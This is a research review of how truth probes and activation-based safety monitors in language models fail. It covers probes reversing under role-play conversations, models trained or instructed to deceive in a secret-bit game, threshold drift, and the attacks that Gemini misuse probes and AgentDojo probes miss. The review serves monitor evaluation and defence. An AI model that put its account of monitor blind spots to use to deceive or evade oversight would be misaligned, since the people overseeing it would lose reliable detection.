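A frozen probe's ranking reverses if the truth direction turns by more than 90°. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in the instruction-tuned model Gemma 3 27B. The simplest context that caused a reversal was a short exchange containing two mislabeled demonstrations.

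In this exchange, the user says that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two questions follow, with the scripted wrong answers that the Fortune 500 are not US companies and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The prompt therefore combines an instruction with demonstrations, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test the demonstrations alone.

They trained the probe on yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with nothing else in the prompt. The model received each question once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and the probe read the hidden state at that word. Because the researchers supplied both answers, the probe could evaluate an answer whether or not the model would have chosen it. They summarize its readings with a margin score:

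margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, and the sum runs over all questions. Suppose the right and wrong answers score 2.0 and −1.5 on one question, 1.0 and −0.5 on a second, and 0.5 and 1.0 on a third. The differences are 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 4.5. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the margin, but one large reversal can outweigh several correctly ordered pairs. The margin also grows with the number of questions, so it is hard to compare between question sets of different sizes.

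The probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones on held-out questions with no other text. The opposite-day instruction alone greatly reduced the separation, and the margin was negative after the two demonstrations. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction trained on ethical questions reversed in the same way, and Qwen3-14B gave similar but noisier results.

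Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had all along been detecting which answer the model is supposed to give, rather than which answer is factually correct. In ordinary use, these are the same answer.

### Conversations that reverse a more robust probe

They therefore trained a second probe on the same questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labeled the factually right answer as right in both cases. This probe could not succeed by detecting the expected answer, because that answer is wrong on opposite day. They also picked a layer where the probe worked well on general questions in every context they planned to test, including long conversations.

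They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma's answers and which answers the robust probe scored higher.

| Questions | Earlier conversation | Gemma's accuracy | Higher probe scores |
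|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Right answers |
| General facts | Consciousness | 95.0% | Right answers |
| General facts | Chakras | 95.0% | Right answers |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Right answers |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 36.4% | Wrong answers |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Right answers |
| Chakras | Chakras | 0% | Wrong answers |

The conversations reversed the probe only on questions about their own topic, so an operator who checked the probe on general facts during the chakra conversation would have found nothing wrong.

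In each row, the probe also favors the answers that Gemma mostly gives. Training on opposite-day cases removed this pattern for the opposite-day prompt but not for the conversations.

The chakra results are firmer evidence than the consciousness results because their answer key is less disputed. The consciousness questions include "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and the researchers count "No" as the factual answer.

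Gemma had written neither conversation, but when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the probe reversed in much the same way. The reversal also appeared in nearly every layer where they could read factuality reliably, from about layer 25 onward. In GPT-J, wrong labels reduced accuracy mainly in the late layers, but the two measurements aren't directly comparable because the Gemma probe reads the state at the answer word and the GPT-J results come from the position before it.

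The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Size could explain this, or the small model may make less use of a long context.

A change late in the conversation can partly undo the reversal. The researchers extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the user says the model is under evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier claims. The margin on chakra questions moved back toward the right answers but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean worse answers.

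Training a probe without labeled answers did not prevent the reversal. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on yes-or-no questions, without being told which answers are right. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy when there was no prior conversation. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, even on general facts.

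The effect of steering can reverse too. In a separate experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" in an empty prompt. Adding the same direction made "Yes" less likely after the chakra conversation, but more likely, as intended, after the consciousness conversation.

All of these probes score answers that the researchers supplied. Tran froze a correctness probe after the first turn of a conversation and tracked its scores for the model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC on held-out questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649 after a user disputed the answer and proposed a plausible wrong one, while P(True) barely changed (0.852 to 0.862). When the user only asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score for that answer rose by an average of 0.32, so the probe seemed to track the answer the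 model kept. The rise was smaller in Llama-3-8B and did not appear consistently on held-out questions in four other models. Even for Qwen, the probe's ranking of answers became less accurate but did not reverse.

### Fiction and the role-playing explanation

Text on an unusual topic is not enough to reverse the probe. Lampinen and colleagues had a user ask for a science-fiction story and scripted the model's reply. The probe's readings on related questions hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still much less than after the conversations.

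In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's readings on consciousness questions swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Gemma's knowledge presumably didn't change from one message to the next. The researchers conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is currently playing, which they consider more likely than a lasting change in anything like a belief. This explanation also fits the similar results from replayed and real conversations, since both give the model the same role.

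The stories are weaker support than the argument. If Gemma still answered questions about the sun correctly after the story, the output of a probe that tracks the model's likely answer would also have stayed the same, whether or not Gemma was role-playing.

Explicit role-playing also has much smaller effects in some experiments. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B adopt 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. They either described the persona in the system prompt or supplied up to 32 questions with biographical answers that hinted at the speaker's identity. These question-answer pairs are formatted like demonstrations but aren't mislabeled. The researchers then applied a frozen truth probe to false statements that people of the persona's time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and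 to false statements that those people would have rejected.

The period's false beliefs gained 0.46 on the probe's raw scale relative to other falsehoods with 32 biographical pairs, and 0.86 with a description. All 15 personas showed a gain under both methods, but the period's beliefs still scored close to the other falsehoods, below the range of true statements. Truths that the period would have rejected did not reliably score lower either. With the biographical pairs, the model identified as the persona in only about half of its answers, which may partly explain their weaker effect. With the description, it did so every time, so a failure to adopt the role can't explain why that effect was also limited.

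One difference between the studies is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, where the model isn't asserting them, but they report that moving the statements to the model's own turn did not significantly change their results. What the model has already said may matter more. In the chakra conversation, the model had made many claims about the topic of the questions, whereas a biography need not mention the aether. Neither study tested this difference separately.

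### Labels that coincide in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how a probe can reverse while the truth remains readable. It uses a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
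|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe for the secret bit on ally prompts only, the secret bit matches the prescribed answer in every training case. Logistic regression uses only hidden states and labels, so it would produce the same weights whichever of the two the researcher meant to probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". Neither more ally prompts nor a perfect score on held-out ally prompts can resolve it.

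The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rivals. For any score s and a label that is 0 or 1, AUROC is

AUROC(s, label) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ · P(s₁ = s₀)

where s₁ is the score of a random case labeled 1 and s₀ that of a random case labeled 0. On rival prompts, the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0. Replacing one label with the other swaps s₁ and s₀:

AUROC(s, prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ · P(s₀ = s₁) = 1 − AUROC(s, truth)

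The last step holds because the probabilities of a higher score, a lower score and a tie must sum to 1. For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival prompts whose secret bit is 1, and 0.9 and 0.5 to two whose secret bit is 0. Pairing each prompt from the first group with each from the second gives four pairs. Only one (0.6 against 0.5) is in the right order for the truth, so the AUROC for the truth is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so the AUROC for that answer is 0.75.

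A truth AUROC near zero and a prescribed-answer AUROC near one are therefore the same result. The low truth AUROC does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth. This equivalence holds for any score, including random numbers, so it also does not show whether the probe generally detects truth or the prescribed answer.

The same ambiguity arises when the deception comes from an instruction alone. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions? (2025)* trained separate probes under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False" as instructed. If the deceptive instruction always calls for the opposite of the truth, a probe that perfectly predicts the instructed answer also perfectly separates true statements from false ones, with the labels reversed. Its accuracy under that instruction therefore can't show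 whether it detects the truth or the instructed answer.

### Training on honest and deceptive contexts together

Adding rival prompts labeled with the secret bit to the training data distinguishes the two interpretations, because a probe that detects the prescribed answer gets the rival cases wrong. Jayabahu also had to separate the secret bit from the word the model is about to write, so each prompt assigns two random letters to 0 and 1, and the model replies with a letter.

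Some of the models learned to deceive through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to favor rewarded answers. Others kept their original weights and were instructed to deceive rivals. None received mislabeled demonstrations. The probes read the final-layer hidden state just before the answer. The table shows their AUROC for the secret bit on held-out rival prompts.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
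|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The top row averages three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for the ally-only probe. The secret bit was fully readable from the same hidden states with the mixed probe, although the ally-only result alone could suggest that reinforcement learning had taught Gemma to conceal it.

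In the last two rows, reinforcement learning produced a model that gives every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit, so it lies about half the time. Its ally-only probe did not reverse, even though the training labels were just as ambiguous. Perfect aliasing therefore allows a reversal but does not guarantee one.

The mixed probe's direction differed from the ally-only probe's by roughly 54° to 58° in the final layer of four models, so it is not simply the ally-only probe with its sign changed, which would differ by 180°. The mixed probe also can't recover the bit from a weighted sum of a linear signal for the prescribed answer and one for the user's role, because it would have to keep the prescribed answer for allies and flip it for rivals.

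The results also depended on the layer. In one run of the rewarded Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked the bit well through layer 16, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. Jayabahu cites Alex Mallen and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on contexts where a model answers truthfully. In contexts where it doesn't, their middle-layer probes usually gave the right answer, but some late-layer probes followed the model's output.

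### What the recovered bit does and does not establish

The mixed probe had the advantage of training on 700 examples, about twice as many as the ally-only probe. Its training data also included graded rival prompts from the same game as the test. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The records don't include the mixed probe's AUROC on held-out ally prompts, which we would need to confirm that a single probe works for both kinds of user.

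A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input rather than a judgement about what is true. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to infer the bit. One gives the lengths of two queues and sets the bit to 1 if the first is shorter, while others reverse the rule. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, a delay that is good evidence against simple copying.

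But this model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time. Its ally-only probe fell only moderately below chance, to a low of 0.374. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit. So only the version that states the bit produced reliable deception, a nearly perfect reversal and a fully recoverable truth together.

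Recovering the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it in the form the probe detects. In the instructed Gemma, when rivals asked about a bit of 1, pushing the hidden state along the ally-only direction at layer 32 changed the share of truthful answers from 16.1% to 92.9%. The mixed direction, which measured the truth better, changed it only from 36.5% to 52.4%. Steering might work partly by favoring the answer 1 over 0, so even the large effect doesn't identify what the ally-only direction represents.

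### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree

In the invented examples above, refitting the probe in each new context shows whether the truth is still encoded, because the new training data include the kind of case on which the probe is tested. If the training data include only honest cases, refitting can create a reversal.

Jayabahu demonstrated this with fifteen versions of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, all with the same model weights. Jayabahu trained one probe only on ally prompts with a reference version of the instruction and kept it frozen, then refitted a probe on ally prompts for each of the other fourteen versions. On rival prompts, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

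The gap was largest with the most forceful instruction, which told the model to lie to every rival without exception. On the same rival prompts, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. Most of the difference came from which of two probes, equally accurate on the ally prompts, the regression happened to find. Someone who had only refitted the probe might have reported that the forceful wording reversed the model's representation of truth.

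The model's behavior doesn't explain the difference either. Under two of the instructions, it lied to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took a mixed probe trained on prompts that state the bit and applied it unchanged to the rewarded Gemma on prompts where the bit has to be inferred. Its score fell to 0.282, while probes refitted on those prompts reached 1.000 by layer 24. A frozen probe measures whether an old readout still works, and a refitted one measures what a regression can find with the new training data, so neither score alone shows how the representation changed.

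### Swapped labels in demonstrations

The argument also applies to the film reviews, although this is an inference, because neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Jayabahu trained a probe on labeled reviews. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on prompts with correctly labeled demonstrations, and each new review appears once with the answer "Positive" and once with "Negative". The answer that is right by the ordinary meaning of the words is always the one that follows the demonstrations, so these two properties have the same labels throughout training, just as the secret bit and the prescribed answer do for allies.

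When the labels in all the demonstrations are swapped, each answer is correct by either ordinary meaning or the demonstrated mapping, but not both. If the frozen probe's AUROC for ordinary meaning falls to 0.2, its AUROC for the demonstrated mapping is therefore 0.8. The model may still represent "The cast is superb" as praise, and the probe may have been detecting agreement with the demonstrations all along. To separate ordinary meaning from agreement with the demonstrations, the probe's training data would have to include swapped prompts graded by ordinary meaning.

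Supplying both answers matters here because, if the model fully adopts the swap, all of its own answers are wrong by ordinary meaning. A correctness probe's AUROC is then undefined, since there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. With random labels, no second label is the complement of the first.

With three or more classes, the training labels are just as ambiguous, but a reversal is harder to recognize. Suppose the demonstrations consistently replace each of K labels with one particular wrong label. Each review then has one answer that is right by ordinary meaning, one that the demonstrations prescribe, and K − 2 that are neither. Take a probe that gives the prescribed answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. The right answer loses to the prescribed one and ties with the K − 2 others, so among K − 1 wrong answers its AUROC is

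AUROC for ordinary meaning = (K − 2) / [2(K − 1)]

| Number of labels | Ordinary meaning | Demonstrated mapping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.46 |

With fourteen topics, a probe that perfectly detects the demonstrated answer looks like one performing at chance. A researcher who saw only the 0.46 figure would probably conclude that the context had erased the signal.

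The sum of the two AUROCs is no longer fixed either. With three labels, a probe that scores both the right and the prescribed answers above the remaining one has an AUROC of 0.75 for each. So a high AUROC for the ordinary meaning no longer rules out that the probe is also responding to the demonstrations. Comparing only the right answer with the prescribed one makes the two AUROCs sum to one again.

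### Whether the two findings conflict

Mixed training made the probe read truth correctly again in Jayabahu's game, but in Gemma 3 a probe trained on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts still reversed later. The results differ because Jayabahu tested the mixed probe on new prompts from the same game, while Lampinen and colleagues tested theirs on conversations unlike anything in its training data.

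Mixed training rules out only the alternatives that disagree with the truth somewhere in the training data. On opposite day, a speaker knows the right answer and says the opposite. In the chakra conversation, the character seems to mean what it says. Under this reading, which goes beyond what the researchers tested, a third candidate label survives:

| Context | Right answer | Answer the context calls for | What the character holds true |
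|---|---|---|---|
| No other text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chakra conversation | Yes | No | No |

The robust probe was trained on cases like the first two rows. Those cases rule out the possibility that it tracks the answer the context calls for, but they can't show whether it tracks the facts or the character's view, because the two always match. A probe that tracked the character's view would pass every opposite-day test and reverse in the chakra conversation. The role-playing explanation predicts the same results, so the reversal supports Jayabahu's argument more than it contradicts it. Jayabahu's mixed probe also failed outside its own training contexts, on prompts with an inferred bit.

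Training a probe on more varied data helps, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found with Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, transferred well among the five. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 both for lies told to agree with a user and for statements made after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind. The paper still warns developers that "coverage is never guaranteed", because a new form of deception could escape a broadly trained detector.

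Its labels for the pretend-dishonest statements are the reverse of those in the opposite-day training. A true statement counts as a lie because the user has asked for false ones. An AUROC of 0.55 for honesty in this sense is 0.45 for literal truth, so the ordinary probes tracked neither well. The jointly trained probe learned to follow the reversed expectation, whereas the robust probe in Gemma learned to ignore one. Hidden states apparently contain enough information to train either kind of probe, and the researcher's labels determine which one results. Anyone training a monitor for swapped demonstrations would also have to decide first what "correct" means.

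We don't know whether Gemma still encodes the facts about chakras after the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a probe on graded answers from within it, as Jayabahu did for rivals. Chakra questions alone wouldn't be enough for such a test. Gemma answered all of them wrongly, so the correct answer was always the opposite of the one it gave, and a probe could pass by detecting Gemma's answers and reversing them. Adding general questions from the same conversation would prevent this, because Gemma answered 95% of them correctly.

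## Tests of activation monitors on unfamiliar and hostile input

A monitor can fail long before its probe's rankings reverse. Operators act on alarms, which depend on a score threshold, so a context that shifts every score slightly can silence the alarms or set them off constantly.

### From a score to an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the usual rule:

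alarm if sigmoid(f(H) + b) > τ

Here H holds the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, f(H) + b is the probe's raw score, and τ is the threshold. A common way to choose τ is to score a set of harmless cases and pick the value that only 1% of the scores exceed, which requires no harmful examples. The false alarm rate has to be low because most traffic is harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 75% of them with a 1% false alarm rate will raise 750 correct alarms per million requests and almost 10,000 false ones.

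Suppose raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 75% of harmful cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens when a new context shifts the scores but the threshold stays at 2.33. The last column gives the detection rate after the operator resets the threshold to restore a 1% false-alarm rate in the new context.

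| Effect of the context | False alarms | Harmful cases caught | AUROC | Caught after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Raises every score by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Lowers only harmful scores by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |

When all scores fall together, the monitor misses most harmful cases until the operator lowers the threshold. When only the scores for harmful cases fall, no threshold restores the old performance. The AUROC of 0.92 still looks good, even though the monitor catches only half as many harmful cases as before.

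False alarms also add up when a monitor reads the same task repeatedly, as it does with an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent readings as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the false-alarm rate for one reading. At 5% per reading, the chance over ten readings is 40%. If the readings depend on each other, it can be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

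### When a new threshold helps and when it doesn't

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found failures that came almost entirely from the threshold. They set a probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to the target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. These failures were caused by a change in the model's weights rather than its context.

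*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse. One detector was a linear probe trained on four models. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, the probe flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real users. Part of the gap probably arose because the curated instructions came from a dataset that also supplied some of the probe's training examples.

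Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% or less, but average detection over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95%, depending on the model, to 40–71%. When the threshold was set to target 1% false alarms, average detection was 19–42%.

The probe missed some kinds of attack completely. On Vicuna, it had an AUROC of 0.885 for attacks that append an optimized string to the request, but it caught none of them at either threshold. This can happen if the attacks all score higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the top few percent of them, where the thresholds lie.

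In Gao's tests, a monitor combining hidden states with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognizing high-stakes requests, but caught only 64% of them at a nominal 5% false-alarm budget. Much of that shortfall came from a threshold stricter than the budget required, since the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%. A test on agents gives better evidence that thresholds transfer badly. Two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Gao calculates that even the smaller increase would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

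Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, report that thresholds and calibration deteriorate before ranking does when prompt wording shifts, though their score is computed from attention rather than hidden states. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows that ranking can fail too: when probes were moved between safety benchmarks for vision-language models, AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.67. New thresholds restored the 5% false-alarm rate, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of hazards. They caught at most 15% even when thresholds were chosen using the test answers, while probes trained on the new benchmarks caught 34% to 89%.

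Activation monitors also misclassify harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on broad data but between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 closely matched pairs. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

None of these experiments varied demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues found that demonstrations shift a model's output probabilities, so it is plausible that they also shift a probe's scores.

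### Long prompts and long conversations

Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read every token's hidden state at a layer halfway through the model. Most were trained on short prompts and a small number of conversations, including only 41 multi-turn attacks.

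The long test prompts surrounded a request with code from several software projects, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The table gives error rates in percent, with missed attacks first and false alarms second. Its last row gives the results for a language model that reads the prompt as text.

| Classifier | Long prompts | Multi-turn conversations |
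|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13, 0.5 | 63.32, 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73, 13.55 | 5.41, 75.41 |
| Attention probe | 87.88, 0.0 | 35.91, 3.28 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34, 1.17 | 29.34, 4.92 |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03, 1.23 | 26.25, 11.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06, 0.7 | 13.51, 19.67 |

The simplest probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages the scores of all tokens. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and the surrounding code has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as for the code alone. The probe that takes the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but any harmless passage with a high enough score can trigger it. It flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, which discussed security topics.

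An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The researchers selected the rolling version for further tests. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It handled long prompts well without having been trained on them. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when trained on long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much.

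The new design helped less with conversations. The rolling probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The false-alarm rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so small differences between them mean little.

Kramár and colleagues mention many-shot jailbreaking, where a prompt contains hundreds of harmful demonstrations, as a shift their probes should withstand, but they don't report a separate test of it. Their long prompts contain code, so the results are relevant to demonstrations only as evidence about prompt length. A long block of demonstrations would dilute a score averaged over tokens, as long code does. This dilution would not affect a correctness probe that reads a single token at the end of the prompt or answer. If swapped labels had changed the hidden state at that token, a better way of combining tokens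 would not help.

### Agents under attack

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained correctness probes on harmless agent runs to predict whether the agent's next tool call would be wrong. The agents worked through simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test environment. The researchers then applied the probes, unchanged, to other tasks under three kinds of attack, including prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

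They compared the probe with three measures of output uncertainty, including the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong calls, with the probe first and entropy second.

| Model | Harmless runs | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699, 0.718 | 0.676, 0.723 | 0.621, 0.711 | 0.711, 0.733 |
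| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621, 0.799 | 0.642, 0.819 | 0.575, 0.782 | 0.642, 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695, 0.736 | 0.702, 0.763 | 0.431, 0.758 | 0.731, 0.759 |

With prompt injection and tool poisoning, the probes' AUROCs stayed within 0.04 of their values on harmless runs, but system override lowered all three. Of 72 comparisons between the probe and the uncertainty measures, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. The probe's AUROC there was 0.431, which may not be a true reversal because the researchers tested the probe against the other measures and not against chance.

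The probes were also weak to begin with. The researchers trained them on 1,027 harmless steps across all three models, and mostly fitted a separate probe for each step of a task. Each probe reads only the last layer, just before the tool call, whereas entropy is computed from the call itself. A probe trained on more data and reading a better layer might perform better. The experiment also doesn't show that entropy is a safe substitute, since false passages can lead models to give wrong answers with low uncertainty.

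Prompts that contain an attack also differ from ordinary prompts in other ways, and a probe can rely on those differences. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect injected instructions in AgentDojo. A classifier given only seven numbers describing text lengths and the position in the conversation, and nothing from the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

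They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. In applications seen during training, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. They cut these rates to 17% and 11% by adding such cases and attacks stripped of their formatting to the training data, and by using a slightly different classifier. Most of the improvement came from the data. In applications not seen during training, the improved probes still raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks, while the standard probes caught 95%.

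The tests in this section use injected text and hostile instructions, but demonstrations also require carefully matched comparisons. Adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer and changes its format, so isolating the effect of wrong labels on a monitor requires a comparison with correct labels on the same examples in the same order.

Models might also try to influence a monitor themselves. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found that no model learned to lower a monitor's score from feedback in its prompt, although one could raise it.

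### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can become less accurate on unfamiliar input even when nobody is trying to fool it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. They trained probes on ten models to separate true statements from false ones.

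On simple factual statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but their AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets and in P(True). The decline was more than twenty times as steep in Llama-3.1-70B as in Gemma-3-4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decline was at least as steep on questions the model normally answers correctly.

Haller and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kind of altered wording, and the hidden states still separated true from false statements less well. The loss therefore isn't only due to a frozen probe using the wrong direction. Some of it may be reasonable, because typos can make a statement's meaning unclear and machine translations can contain mistakes. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, their measure of unfamiliarity, so unfamiliarity in that sense doesn't fully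 explain the loss.

Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones without refitting. Haller and colleagues trained non-linear probes on negated statements, and these did as well as probes trained on the originals, so the activations still contained information about truth.

These results concern the wording of the statement, so they are weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations placed before an unchanged question. Consistent demonstrations may even make the question's format more familiar. The P(True) test included six demonstrations, but the researchers did not vary them.

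Frozen probes sometimes keep working when the wording changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt go together. In six models, a frozen probe for these errors kept its advantage over the model's own confidence when the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material. The average advantage was 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, the advantage remained in five of the six models.

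### Evaluating a monitor before relying on it

Training and test data should cover the contexts in which a monitor will be used, with harmless cases that match the harmful ones in length, format and position. For a monitor of answers to few-shot prompts, these would include correct, random and consistently swapped labels, several demonstration orders, and prompts with no demonstrations. At least one kind of context should appear only in the test data, since the output of a probe trained on mixed contexts can still reverse in a new one. Jayabahu also recommends reporting a frozen probe's results beside those of refitted probes.

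AUROC alone is not enough to evaluate a monitor. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the actual false-alarm rate on realistic traffic and the detection rate for each kind of attack, both at a stated threshold. A monitor can have a good average across contexts and still catch nothing in one of them.

Checking a threshold can take dozens or hundreds of cases in each context. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If 5% of all harmless cases score above a given level, the chance that none of the m cases does is 0.95ᵐ. Gao uses this reasoning to show that an operator needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. For a rate of 1%, the same formula gives 299 cases. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent cases, and the guarantee applies only to the context the cases came from.

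Separate thresholds help only if the system can detect which context it is in. Otherwise, it has to use one threshold for all contexts. Suppose some prompts in the invented example raise every score by 1. Keeping false alarms at 1% on those prompts requires a threshold of 3.33, at which the monitor catches only 37% of harmful cases in ordinary prompts.

The stored prompts used to reset the threshold must actually be harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of theirs with the harmful prompts that scored highest, the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold. A correctness monitor also needs graded answers to set its threshold. If demonstrations have made the model less accurate, the monitor can be failing even when its overall alarm rate is stable.

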